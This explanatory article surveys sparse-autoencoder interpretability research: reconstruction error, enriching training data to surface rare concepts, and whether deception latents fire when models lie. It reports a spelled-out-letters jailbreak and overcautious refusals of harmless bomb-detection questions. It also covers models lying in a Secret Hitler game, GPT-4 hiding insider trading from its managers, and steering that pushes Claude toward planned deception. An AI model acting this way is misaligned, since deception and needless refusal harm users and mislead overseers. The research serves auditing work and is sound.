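‖e‖² ≈ a·x + a₀

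e ≈ Mx + q

The upper regression predicts only the size of the error, measured by its squared norm, while the lower one predicts the whole error vector. Engels and colleagues call the lower regression's prediction the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error.

Suppose a model has two features in perpendicular directions and the SAE has a latent for only one. The error is the other feature's component of x, which a matrix M can pick out exactly, so all of the error is linear. Now suppose the SAE has both latents, but one of them outputs 0 when its feature's strength is below 2. The error is 1.5 when that feature has strength 1.5, and 0 when it has strength 3. No straight line fits these errors well, which means much of the error is nonlinear and comes from the SAE.

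In their summary, Engels and colleagues say that a linear function of x predicts more than 90% of the variation in the error's norm and about half of the error vector. Across SAEs, the figures range from 70% to 95% for the norm and from 15% to 72% for the vector. Reconstructions tend to be about 10% too short, but this explains only part of the linearly predictable error. If that error only restored the missing length, it would point in the same direction as x, but its cosine similarity with x was only about 0.5.

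They suggest the norm is so predictable because much of the error is a sum of features that the SAE hasn't learned. Suppose two such features have perpendicular unit directions y₁ and y₂, and strengths 2 and 3 when present. If both are present, the squared norm of the error is 4 + 9 = 13. The dot product of the error with the vector a = 2y₁ + 3y₂ is also 13, and it still equals the squared norm when only one feature is present.

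### What a larger dictionary would fix

At the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, provided that L0 stayed the same. The total error fell, but it appeared to be heading for a floor above the nonlinear error. By extending both trends, Engels and colleagues divided the error into three parts:

| Part of the error | Effect of a larger dictionary | Suggested cause |
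|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Shrinks | Features that don't have a latent yet |
| Remaining linear error | Stays | Dense structure that a few latents can't represent |
| Nonlinear error | Stays | Mostly mistakes that the SAE introduces |

Only the absent features are a reason to train a larger SAE. Allowing more active latents per token reduces the nonlinear error, but a better encoder hardly reduces it. When the researchers kept the dictionary fixed and used a slower search to choose the active latents, the total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed.

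The suggested causes are less certain than the trends. Shi and colleagues note that the dense component is a proposed explanation that nobody has identified in a trained model. Engels and colleagues tested their method on artificial activations with known amounts of added noise. Their estimates closely matched the noise on activations built from an SAE's own latents, but the method failed on sums of random vectors. The nonlinear error also decreased somewhat with dictionary size at other layers.

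The researchers also trained new SAEs on each kind of error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its labels were about five percentage points less accurate. This is consistent with the idea that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, but the differences are small, and nonlinear error must have some structure because the SAE explained 41% of its variance.

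*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives stronger support for the idea that linear error contains missing features. It trained SAEs only on medical text. These SAEs left a smaller error than Google's general-purpose SAEs, and less of it was linear. The narrower training seems to have turned some of the linear error into latents.

Both the linear and the nonlinear error in SAE reconstructions affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues replaced the model's activations with SAE reconstructions, its predictions got worse. Adding back either error improved them roughly in proportion to the size of that error.

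### Unexplained variance is not the same as rare features

Olah used "dark matter" for features that may be too rare for any SAE to find, while Engels and colleagues use it for unexplained variance. A variable that occurs once in ten million tokens adds almost nothing to the average variance, and it had only about a 2% chance of appearing at all in their 247,000 tokens. The trends they report therefore provide very little evidence about rare features.

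Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes token by token. Multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well, so the larger SAE mostly failed on the same tokens. An auditor therefore can't use a larger SAE of the same kind as an independent check on the tokens that the smaller one reconstructed badly. The larger SAE may still have latents for rarer concepts, as the larger Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs did, but those concepts appear on too few tokens to affect this comparison.

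### A refusal that researchers could not trace

In April 2025, Anthropic published an example in which the error hid something an auditor would want to know. Its researchers were studying how a Haiku model decides to refuse requests. They spelled out "bomb" as separate capital letters, then asked the model to put the letters together and tell them how to make one. The model refused.

To find out why, they built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active latent contributed to other latents and to the model's output. The latents came from a cross-layer transcoder. An error node represents the part of an MLP block's output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Error nodes can influence the output like any other node, but they have no labels.

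The researchers had expected the model to refuse because it recognised a request to make a bomb. But the graph contained no latents that seemed specific to making bombs, and the word "make" had little influence. This suggested that the model would refuse even if the request were harmless. When they changed "make" to "detect", the model refused as though the user had asked for help creating explosives. It also refused to explain how to detect a bomb when only the word "bomb" was spelled out, although it answered the same question in ordinary spelling.

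So the graph led to a discovery that the researchers confirmed without using the transcoder, but it didn't explain the refusal. A latent for bombs promoted some of the latents for harmful requests, yet it was even more active on the harmless question that the model had answered. When the researchers set it aside and traced the early harmful-request latents back further, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculated that the model had learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training, and that spelled-out words resemble them. They found no latent for obscured text that would support this.

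Error nodes can also carry information about common variables. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". They scored the model's performance from 0, when it had no information about the specific sentence, to 1, when it did as well as the unaltered model. Replacing the errors in most layers with their averages lowered the score to 0.13. Restoring the original values of about 25 latents in the later layers then raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85.

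The model therefore seems to have used the errors to compute those later latents. Grammatical number is common, so rarity can't explain why it was missing. The researchers suspect that the errors hold intermediate steps of a computation that spans several layers, which an SAE for any one layer might not capture. Removing so many errors may also have given the later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive.

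### Using probes to measure lost information

If a linear probe on the full activation vector x detects a concept but no single latent does, the dictionary has either lost the information or spread it across too many latents for a short list to capture. Training another probe on the reconstruction x̂ helps distinguish these cases.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this comparison for harmful intent, meaning that a user is asking for something harmful. They trained probes at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks attached. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The test also included prompts that looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

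A linear probe on the full activations had an AUC of 0.999 on the new data. No single SAE latent could fit the training examples. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did noticeably worse on the new data than the linear probe. Further SAE training on chat data closed about half of the gap.

The next table shows how much AUC a linear probe lost when the researchers trained it on reconstructions instead of full activations:

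| Test data | Public SAE | SAE with further chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| New datasets and jailbreaks | 0.048 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the reconstruction kept nearly all the information the probe used. On the new data, the probe would still have scored about 0.95 from the reconstruction. Most of the information about harmful intent was therefore in the reconstruction, although no single latent matched harmful intent, and an auditor who looked only in the error would have missed most of that information.

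The loss of 0.048 suggests the error contained information useful for recognising new jailbreaks. But the probe trained on reconstructions may also have relied more on accidental patterns in the training prompts. Training a probe on reconstructions of the new prompts would show whether they still contain that information.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak latents. The model may represent harmful intent as many concepts, which the linear probe combines. The SAE may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. They couldn't tell which explanation was right, but they concluded that current SAEs were not the right tool for this task. Their team then made basic SAE research a lower priority.

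Harmful intent could be an unusually hard case for SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore compared probes on 113 datasets, covering subjects such as grammar, sports and medicine. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary probing methods, then picked again with probes built on up to 128 SAE latents added to the options. If SAEs offered something extra, adding them should have raised the test scores.

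With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and it did worse when the test data differed from the training data. The rarer class still made up at least 5% of the examples, so the study did not test concepts anywhere near as rare as those missing from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

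The results depended partly on how the probes used the tokens in a passage. SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the final token. That figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the passage, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information across tokens.

Individual latents also failed in ways that matter for an audit. One seemed to detect the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the test sentences, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. Another latent identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label described names of researchers and scientific authors.

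### Concepts that nobody has named

These comparisons give the SAE and the probe the same labelled examples, which favours the probe. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) makes this point about a model for particle physics. A probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no latent passed the tests for that variable. But the researchers had chosen the variable in advance and labelled it for the probe.

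In the failed jailbreak, for example, nobody had thought to build a probe for "the model refuses because a word is spelled out" because the researchers didn't know this happened. An SAE similarly helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, which outperformed the SAE.

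Ordinary probes can also find such surprises. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that distinguished AI-written from human-written text mainly by its punctuation. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it was also most active on punctuation. But they needed a labelled dataset to train that probe, and there would be none for a hidden goal that nobody suspects.

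### Reading and monitoring the error

Some researchers now look for information in the error itself. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* tests whether a model's activations reveal that a particular document was in its fine-tuning data. Detectors trained on SAE reconstructions did worse than those trained on the original activations, but detectors trained on the error recovered much of the lost signal. The error was more informative than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE. Differences in document length, word choice and activation size did not account for the result. Deleting the relevant latents to protect privacy could therefore leave evidence in the error.

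When an auditor has labels, the obvious choice is to probe the full activation x, because the missing variable may be split between the reconstruction and the error. Kutsyk and colleagues at first found that probes on the error beat probes on x for a range of concepts, but when they trained the probes with a better method, probes on x did best.

Without labels, an auditor could watch the size of the reconstruction error for signs of something unusual. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike an SAE's training data activate more latents and often have a larger reconstruction error. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses reconstruction error to detect attacks, though with an ordinary autoencoder instead of an SAE. That autoencoder trains on safety-related readings from several layers, using only safe inputs, so a high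 error suggests an attack, even of a kind nobody has seen before.

A large error doesn't show which variable caused it, and harmless but unfamiliar text could also trigger the alarm. A linear function of x predicts most of the variation in error size on ordinary text, so a better alarm might trigger only when the error is much larger than that function predicts. It could still miss a rare variable that is weak or that the SAE rebuilds from unrelated latents.

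Another approach changes what ends up in the error. Engels and colleagues suggested giving SAEs a small dense channel for structure that a few latents can't represent. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* tested this on Gemma 2 2B with a 24-dimensional channel that takes in part of each activation before the activation reaches the SAE. The number of dense latents fell by up to 84%, and probes that used a few latents improved. But removing the channel multiplied the model's prediction loss by 7.5, so it carried information the model needed. An auditor would also have to examine the channel's 24 dimensions, which are unlabeled.

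## Training on chosen data to bring out rare concepts

If a concept is too rare in an SAE's training text to get a latent, researchers can add more examples of it to the text without changing the model.

### How much enrichment a concept needs

The largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE has a frequency threshold of one token in 12 million, so a concept that appears on one token in a billion would have to become about 83 times as common to reach it.

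Bringing out a single rare concept takes very little text. A training run of 1.2 billion tokens would need about 100 examples of the concept instead of one. If each example comes in a 1,000-token passage, the passages fill less than 0.01% of the training data. Finding them is harder, because ordinary text contains only about 100 examples in every 100 billion tokens. But searching that much text should take far less compute than training on it, and researchers can also write new examples.

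An auditor who doesn't know the exact concept has to increase a whole domain's share of the training data, and the resources this takes depend on how common the domain already is. In the table, we assume that the concept appears only in that domain and that the SAE still has 12 million alive latents.

| Domain's share of ordinary text | Share after 83-fold enrichment | Rarest concept outside the domain with an even chance of a latent |
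|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 1 in 11.9 million |
| 0.1% | 8% | 1 in 11 million |
| 0.5% | 42% | 1 in 7 million |
| 1% | 83% | 1 in 2 million |

Enriching the training data with text from a narrow domain has almost no effect on the SAE's coverage of other concepts. But if the domain makes up 1% of ordinary text, enriching it reduces coverage of other concepts to below that of the 4-million-latent SAE. A domain that makes up more than 1.2% of the text can't be made 83 times as common, because it would have to exceed 100% of the data.

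### Bioweapons and refusals

In September 2024, Anthropic described an early attempt at enrichment, in which its researchers looked for latents specific to bioweapons but found few in their 34-million-latent dictionary. The most relevant ones concerned materials for making products such as bombs and recreational drugs. After the researchers added synthetic text about bioweapons to the training data, the latent most useful for predicting harmful biology prompts responded to descriptions of modifying pathogens, such as helping a virus survive and remain infectious. Another responded to text about dispersing viral particles. The researchers did not report how much synthetic text they had added or what the dictionary lost as a result.

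Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two SAEs on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open model, with the same settings and 400 million tokens each. They used the Pile, a large collection of mostly non-conversational text, for one SAE and a million real chatbot conversations for the other. They formatted the Pile text as user messages so that both SAEs were trained on the tokens that mark conversation turns.

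They then looked for the refusal direction, which is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model refuse much less often, so the model does use it. They tried to rebuild the direction from a few latents of each SAE, and needed more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

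That chat latent was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Removing its direction from the model reduced refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction. The closest latent in the Pile SAE seemed to track any mention of harm and was often active on words such as "bomb". This fits the frequency explanation, because the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions.

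The training text mattered more than the model version. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. The experiment used only one small model and one SAE per condition, but the differences were large.

### From a few examples to millions of tokens

An auditor may have only a handful of examples of a rare concept. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) use such examples to search for similar text, then continue training a general SAE on the text they find. They call the result a specialised SAE.

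For physics, they started with 9,200 tokens from research papers and collected 13.9 million tokens of related web text, about 1,500 times as much. They compared three ways to search:

- **BM25** looks for documents that share distinctive words with the seed.
- **Dense retrieval** turns each text into a vector and chooses the texts whose vectors are closest to the seed's.
- **TracIn** chooses texts whose effect on the SAE's weights during training would also lower its loss on the seed. Because it is expensive, the researchers applied it only to the 1% of documents that one of the other methods ranked highest.

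They scored each SAE by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how well the model still predicted physics text. Dense retrieval beat BM25, and adding TracIn helped slightly more. All three beat further training on ordinary web text. BM25 did much worse on physics questions and answers than on papers, which suggests that the SAE learned the papers' style as well as their subject when its training data was chosen by matching words. Training repeatedly on the seed had a similar effect, improving results on papers and harming them on questions.

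The researchers also checked whether the specialised SAE covered rarer concepts. They counted a token from the physics papers as covered if it was among the ten tokens that at least one latent promoted most. The specialised SAE covered a clearly larger share of the rare tokens than an SAE trained further on ordinary web text, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms. This measure is indirect, since a latent can promote a rare word without detecting the concept behind it.

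In their most detailed experiment, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then removed the latents that carried gender information and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. For the specialised SAEs, they used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens. The table gives the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four groups.

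| Dictionary | General SAE | Specialised SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 latents | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| 32,768 latents, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| Cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| Cut to 4,096 latents, classifier retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

Specialisation helped most when the dictionary was small, as expected if concepts compete for latents. With the full dictionary, retraining the classifier removed nearly all the advantage.

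This experiment provides little evidence about rare concepts, because gender is common in ordinary text. The researchers also used labelled data from the balanced groups to choose which latents to remove. Sam Marks, who helped develop this way of editing classifiers, notes that simply deleting gendered words also works well on the task.

### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

Even within physics text, common concepts still compete with rare ones. Muhamed's group therefore also changed the loss, using a method called tilted empirical risk minimisation. Ordinary training minimises the average of the losses L₁, …, L_N in a batch of N examples. The tilted version minimises

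(1/t) log[(e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N]

where t is the tilt. As t approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average, and as t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Each example's influence on training is proportional to e^(tL_i).

Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The average loss is 2, and each example has a quarter of the influence on training. With a tilt of t = 1, the tilted loss is about 3.7, and the example with the highest loss has 95% of the influence. The researchers used tilts of 500 and a billion, so training depended almost entirely on the highest-loss example in each batch.

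Muhamed and colleagues first tested tilting on a tiny model trained on children's stories, using an SAE with 64 latents. Tilting lowered the error on rare tokens and the largest error overall, but slightly raised the average error. In the physics SAEs, latents tended to activate more broadly with tilting, and a language model could predict their activity more accurately from their automatic labels. Specialised SAEs without tilting had not shown this improvement. Muhamed and colleagues describe the result as trading precision for recall. A broad latent is more likely to activate when a rare concept is present, but it is less useful for changing that concept alone.

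Tilting also shifted the physics SAEs' coverage towards rare tokens. But the researchers scaled each SAE's curve by its own total coverage, so the result shows that rare tokens made up a larger share of that coverage, not necessarily that the SAEs covered more rare tokens.

Tilting the loss can't replace the search for data. The physics SAEs trained on batches of 4,096 tokens, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would turn up in about one batch in 244,000. Even then, its token would have much influence only if it were among the worst-reconstructed in the batch. Many tokens that aren't rare are also hard to reconstruct, perhaps because they combine many common features, and the tilted loss would give those more weight too.

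A different kind of reweighting addresses interference between features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, gives an example in which two features point in opposite directions, with strengths 1.0 and 0.8. They nearly cancel, so the SAE recovers 0.2 for the stronger feature and 0 for the other. The researchers propose weighting the error in each dimension of the activation, with lower weights for dimensions that mix many features. Nobody can measure that mixing directly, so they use variance as a guide and give higher weights to dimensions with larger variance.

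On Pythia-160M, this weighting raised interpretability scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points. But the weights apply to dimensions, so an example of a rare concept still counts no more than any other example. Under the theory, an SAE with enough latents can recover extremely rare features perfectly because these almost never overlap. The theory therefore doesn't explain why dictionaries that are too small miss rare concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the analysis assumes an idealised SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights, which limits how far it applies to language models.

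### What a specialised dictionary loses

Researchers can also train an SAE on one domain from the start. *Resurrecting the Salmon* trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. These SAEs had between 16,000 and 1 million latents. At the same L0, they explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Google's general-purpose SAEs. One latent tracked infectious mononucleosis and another tracked taste sensations. Example latents from a general SAE on the same kind of text included ones for "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

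Because the remaining error was small and less of it was linear, the researchers conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature its domain requires. That conclusion is too strong, because total error is weak evidence about rare medical concepts. If an SAE needs 100 examples to learn a latent, 50 million tokens are enough only for concepts that appear at least once every 500,000 tokens. Some of the improvement may also come from the format, since about 94% of the examples came from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions.

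Training an SAE on specialised text makes it worse at representing other text. Kissane and colleagues' chat SAE explained 81% of the variance on conversations but only 74% on the Pile, where an SAE trained on the Pile explained 81%. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, found a larger drop on other text when they continued training a general SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on a billion tokens of United Nations debates. To avoid this, they left the general SAE unchanged and trained a second, smaller one to predict its reconstruction error on the debates. The table shows the share of variance explained.

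| Method | General web text | UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Original SAE with further training on debates | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Original SAE plus a second SAE for its errors | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The second SAE has only 1,024 latents, and about five of them are active on each token of the debates. It has no decoder bias, so it adds nothing when all its latents are off. For Russian text, which the original SAE reconstructed badly, a similar addition raised the explained variance from 0.46 to 0.73. An auditor could keep the original SAE's labels and add a small SAE for each domain they want to study.

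However, the new latents may have misleading directions because the error contains only part of a missing feature. In the earlier example with three latents, a second SAE trained on the error would learn the direction (1, 0) instead of (0.6, 0.8). Its latent could still activate whenever the concept was present, but steering the model along that direction would change only part of the concept.

### When nobody knows what to look for

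These methods need someone to choose the data, which makes them partly supervised. An auditor who has 100 examples of a concept could train a probe on them instead. The enriched SAE may still help by breaking the subject into parts that nobody labelled, as it did with pathogen modification and viral dispersal.

Adding examples of a concept to the training data doesn't guarantee that an SAE will learn a latent for it. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained their SAEs further on chat data and tried mixing in the prompts they had used to train their probes for harmful intent. Including these prompts, even repeatedly, did not significantly change how well the latents detected harmful intent. If the model has no single feature for harmful intent, extra data would not produce a single latent for it.

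Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where people know what worries them but have no data that isolates it. For example, they may worry that a model tells them what they already believe instead of what it believes. Its answers look the same wherever those beliefs agree, so the labels needed to train a probe may be hard to obtain. Another researcher doubted that such data would often be missing, since people who put so much effort into interpretability could also put effort into creating the data.

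An auditor can enrich the training data with a broad domain, such as transcripts of AI agents at work or text about AI, without naming the exact variable. The best evidence that this can work is the refusal study, in which the SAE learned a latent for refusals even though its conversations were not a collection of refusals. Researchers could also choose data for its variety instead of its subject. Ghosh and colleagues found that this often produced latents with better automatic labels, while random sampling generally gave better reconstruction. They did not test whether variety brings out rare concepts.

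No one seems to have published a test of an SAE trained on data enriched with agent transcripts. Training only on transcripts could let the decoder bias absorb whatever they all have in common, such as a representation of acting as an agent. Mixing in ordinary text would reduce that risk.

A broad domain may also contain too few examples of the behaviour that matters. Suppose each transcript is 10,000 tokens long, and the model deceives its user in one transcript out of 10,000, for 100 tokens. If transcripts make up a tenth of the SAE's training data, the deception appears on one token in 10 million, just above the threshold for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE. But a training run of 1.2 billion tokens would contain only 12,000 transcripts, and only about one of them would include deception. The SAE would have little chance to separate the deception from the other details of that conversation.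 Generating more transcripts in situations where the model seems likely to deceive would help, but choosing those situations again requires a guess about what the model is hiding.

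## Deception features that stay silent when a model lies

Templeton and colleagues found latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. These sound like what an auditor would want, but the texts that activated them most were fairly ordinary. The treacherous-turn latent responded to complaints about companies that bring in advertising once they dominate a market, and the latent for biding time responded to characters waiting for revenge.

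Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring much from the existence of these latents, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

### Text about deception and intent to deceive

When a model deceives someone, its text may contain no sign of deception. "I am a Liberal" is the same sentence whether it is true or false, so a latent that responds only to descriptions of deception could activate on every such description and still fail to activate on a convincing lie.

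Intent is also hard to label. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) set intent aside and train probes to detect statements that the model believes are false. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that a model's activations before a decision help predict whether it will deceive. But its labels record what the agent did, so the result isn't direct evidence of intent.

Templeton's group asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and Claude claimed that it had. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they set that latent to twice its maximum value, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Someone searching the labels for "deception" would have missed this latent. It is unclear whether Claude was lying, because it may have been playing along or may not have represented the fact that it can't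 forget.

Setting the secrecy latent to five times its maximum activation made Claude plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. This shows that the latent can push the model toward deception, but not that it is active when the model deceives someone without being steered.

### The Secret Agenda game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latents with deception labels activate when a model lies. The test adapts the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden factions. The model receives a written record of five rounds and learns that it is the Fascist Leader, who wins by being elected president. In round six, it is the candidate, and two players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches but state that nobody enforces this.

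All 38 models that played the game lied at least once. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and a model can lie at least once without lying often. For example, a model that lies 20% of the time has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten trials. Grok 3 lied in two of its ten. The prompt told the models to play ruthlessly to win, so the game shows that they will lie when given a strong incentive, but it doesn't show that they lie spontaneously.

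The researchers used SAEs on only two of these models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3 70B. For Gemma 2, they searched the automatic labels in a public dictionary of about 16,000 latents for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". They then checked whether those latents were active when the model lied.

Only one latent, labelled as secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. Latents for deception and betrayal, deception and manipulation, falsehoods in political speech, and misinformation in the news did not activate in most of the examples. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't give activation rates. They also don't compare the lies with honest speeches from the same game, so the secrecy latent may have been responding to the secret roles and hidden loyalties in the prompt rather than to the lies.

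Some of the examples came from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid its use of inside information from its managers. In these examples, Gemma 2 was processing another model's lie. A latent that stays silent on them may mean that Gemma 2 failed to recognise deception in a text, but it is not evidence of what happens inside Gemma 2 when Gemma 2 itself lies.

The researchers don't report a simple check, which is whether a latent labelled "deception and manipulation" is active on the game rule that begins "Deception in official speeches is a violation of the Constitution". If the latent is active on that sentence but silent on the model's speech, it probably tracks text about deception. If it is silent on both, the label is probably wrong, or the latent misses many instances of its concept.

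### Steering more than 100 latents

DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in a version of the game that used snails and slugs instead of political parties. They used a dashboard from the company Goodfire that sets a latent anywhere from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (its maximum). They selected more than 100 latents by hand, with labels related to deception, scheming, identity and concealment.

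Suppressing any single deception latent did not make the model tell the truth. It kept claiming to be a snail even with the "tactical deception and misdirection methods" latent set to either extreme. Changing the identity latents often reduced its answers to fragments such as "I am" and "Who is". As a control, the researchers suppressed a latent for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning bananas. This shows that the dashboard worked, but it is a much easier test because removing a topic only requires avoiding some words, whereas the lie "I am a snail" doesn't mention deception.

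There were three exceptions. Suppressing three latents together occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. Raising a latent for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Raising "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts that normally got honest answers. The first exception is what we would expect if several latents jointly produce a lie, but the model may also have failed to lie simply because it could barely play the game.

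Other results on the same model suggest that lying can be steered. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used an honesty vector, which is not an SAE latent, to steer the impostors in the game Among Us, who win by deceiving their crewmates. The impostors' win rate fell from 51% to 5% with one steering method and to 20% with another. Win rate measures honesty only indirectly, since a weaker model could also lose more often, but the researchers chose methods that had not measurably reduced the model's abilities.

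The deception latents can affect how truthfully the model answers questions, even though suppressing them one at a time didn't stop it from lying in a game. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) steered six latents from Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, including one with the same "tactical deception" label. Truthfulness scores on a set of test questions averaged 0.44 with these latents suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified.

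A latent may detect lies even if steering with it does not reduce them. Golechha (2025) found two SAE latents that detected deception well in the game *Among Us* but could not steer the model to lie less. For an auditor who only wants a warning, the features' failure to activate in Gemma 2 is therefore a more serious problem than the failed steering in Llama.

### Unlabelled activations in an insider-trading task

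In the other half of their study, DeLeeuw's group ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading from a compressed Llama 70B model and sorted its answers into three categories: "engagement" if the model carried out the trade, "helpful" if it found the trade but didn't carry it out, and "refusal" for everything else. Most answers were classed as refusals.

They used SAEs with about 65,000 latents each for an 8B and a 70B Llama model. They averaged each latent's activation over the engagement group and over the refusal group, and picked the latents with the largest differences. Heatmaps of these latents differed clearly between the groups. A two-dimensional t-SNE map of the SAE activations also showed the groups in separate clusters.

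The groups don't measure deception, although the researchers describe the separation as one between deceptive and compliant answers. A model that openly makes an illegal trade counts as engaged, and one that refuses and then lies about its reasons counts as refusing. This sorting ignores the false report to the managers, which was the lie in the GPT-4 experiment.

The labels of the four latents listed for the 8B model suggest that topic explains much of the separation. They are quantity fields in structured data, securities market regulation, financial trading transactions, and trade execution code patterns. An answer that places an order contains quantities and trading commands, while a refusal is more likely to discuss regulations. The prompts also differed in wording, and some wordings may have led to more trades. The behaviour labels also seem to come from the 70B model alone. If so,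 the 8B model's latents separated prompts by what the 70B model did with them, which can't be evidence of the 8B model's own intent.

Chance could contribute to the effect. With 65,000 latents and 149 prompts, about 65 latents would pass a one-in-a-thousand significance test even if the groups did not differ. The researchers selected and displayed the latents on the same data, with no held-out test. Chance is probably not the main explanation, though, because latents that passed by chance would not all be about trading.

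Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, developed a control that would help here. They selected latents that were more active on reasoning than on other text, much as DeLeeuw's group selected theirs. They then inserted a few words associated with each latent into non-reasoning text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents activated, depending on the model, layer and data. Researchers could apply the same control to the insider-trading task by inserting order quantities into a refusal. If the "engagement" latents activated, they would be tracking trading vocabulary.

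*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) finds deception-sensitive latents by comparing average activations under truthful and deceptive instructions. This avoids relying on labels but has a similar problem, because the instructions differ and some of the latents may only track the request to lie.

### Different kinds of lies in Gemma 2 27B

Probing all the latents together is a better test of whether an SAE retains information about lying. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) ran this test on one layer of Gemma 2 27B, using a public SAE with 131,072 latents. They trained one set of probes on the SAE's latents and another on the full activations. The training data included 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration.

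They tested the probes on four other kinds of lie. In one, the model has to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, it hides that it knows the user's gender. The last two involve dangerous subjects. In one of these, the model picks an answer it believes is wrong, and in the other it denies knowing something it knows.

The table gives AUC scores. The "transfer" columns are for logistic regression probes trained on the general examples. The "same kind" columns are for probes trained on half of the examples of one kind of lie and tested on the other half. The probes read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive, with the reply "No" already filled in.

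| Kind of lie | Transfer, full activations | Transfer, SAE latents | Same kind, full activations | Same kind, SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers on dangerous subjects | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Most of the transfer scores are too close to chance to be very informative about SAEs. The "same kind" scores are more useful and average about 0.77 for both representations. The SAE therefore lost little of the information that a probe could use to recognise these lies. The study has no significance tests, so the gap of 0.03 in the bottom row may be noise.

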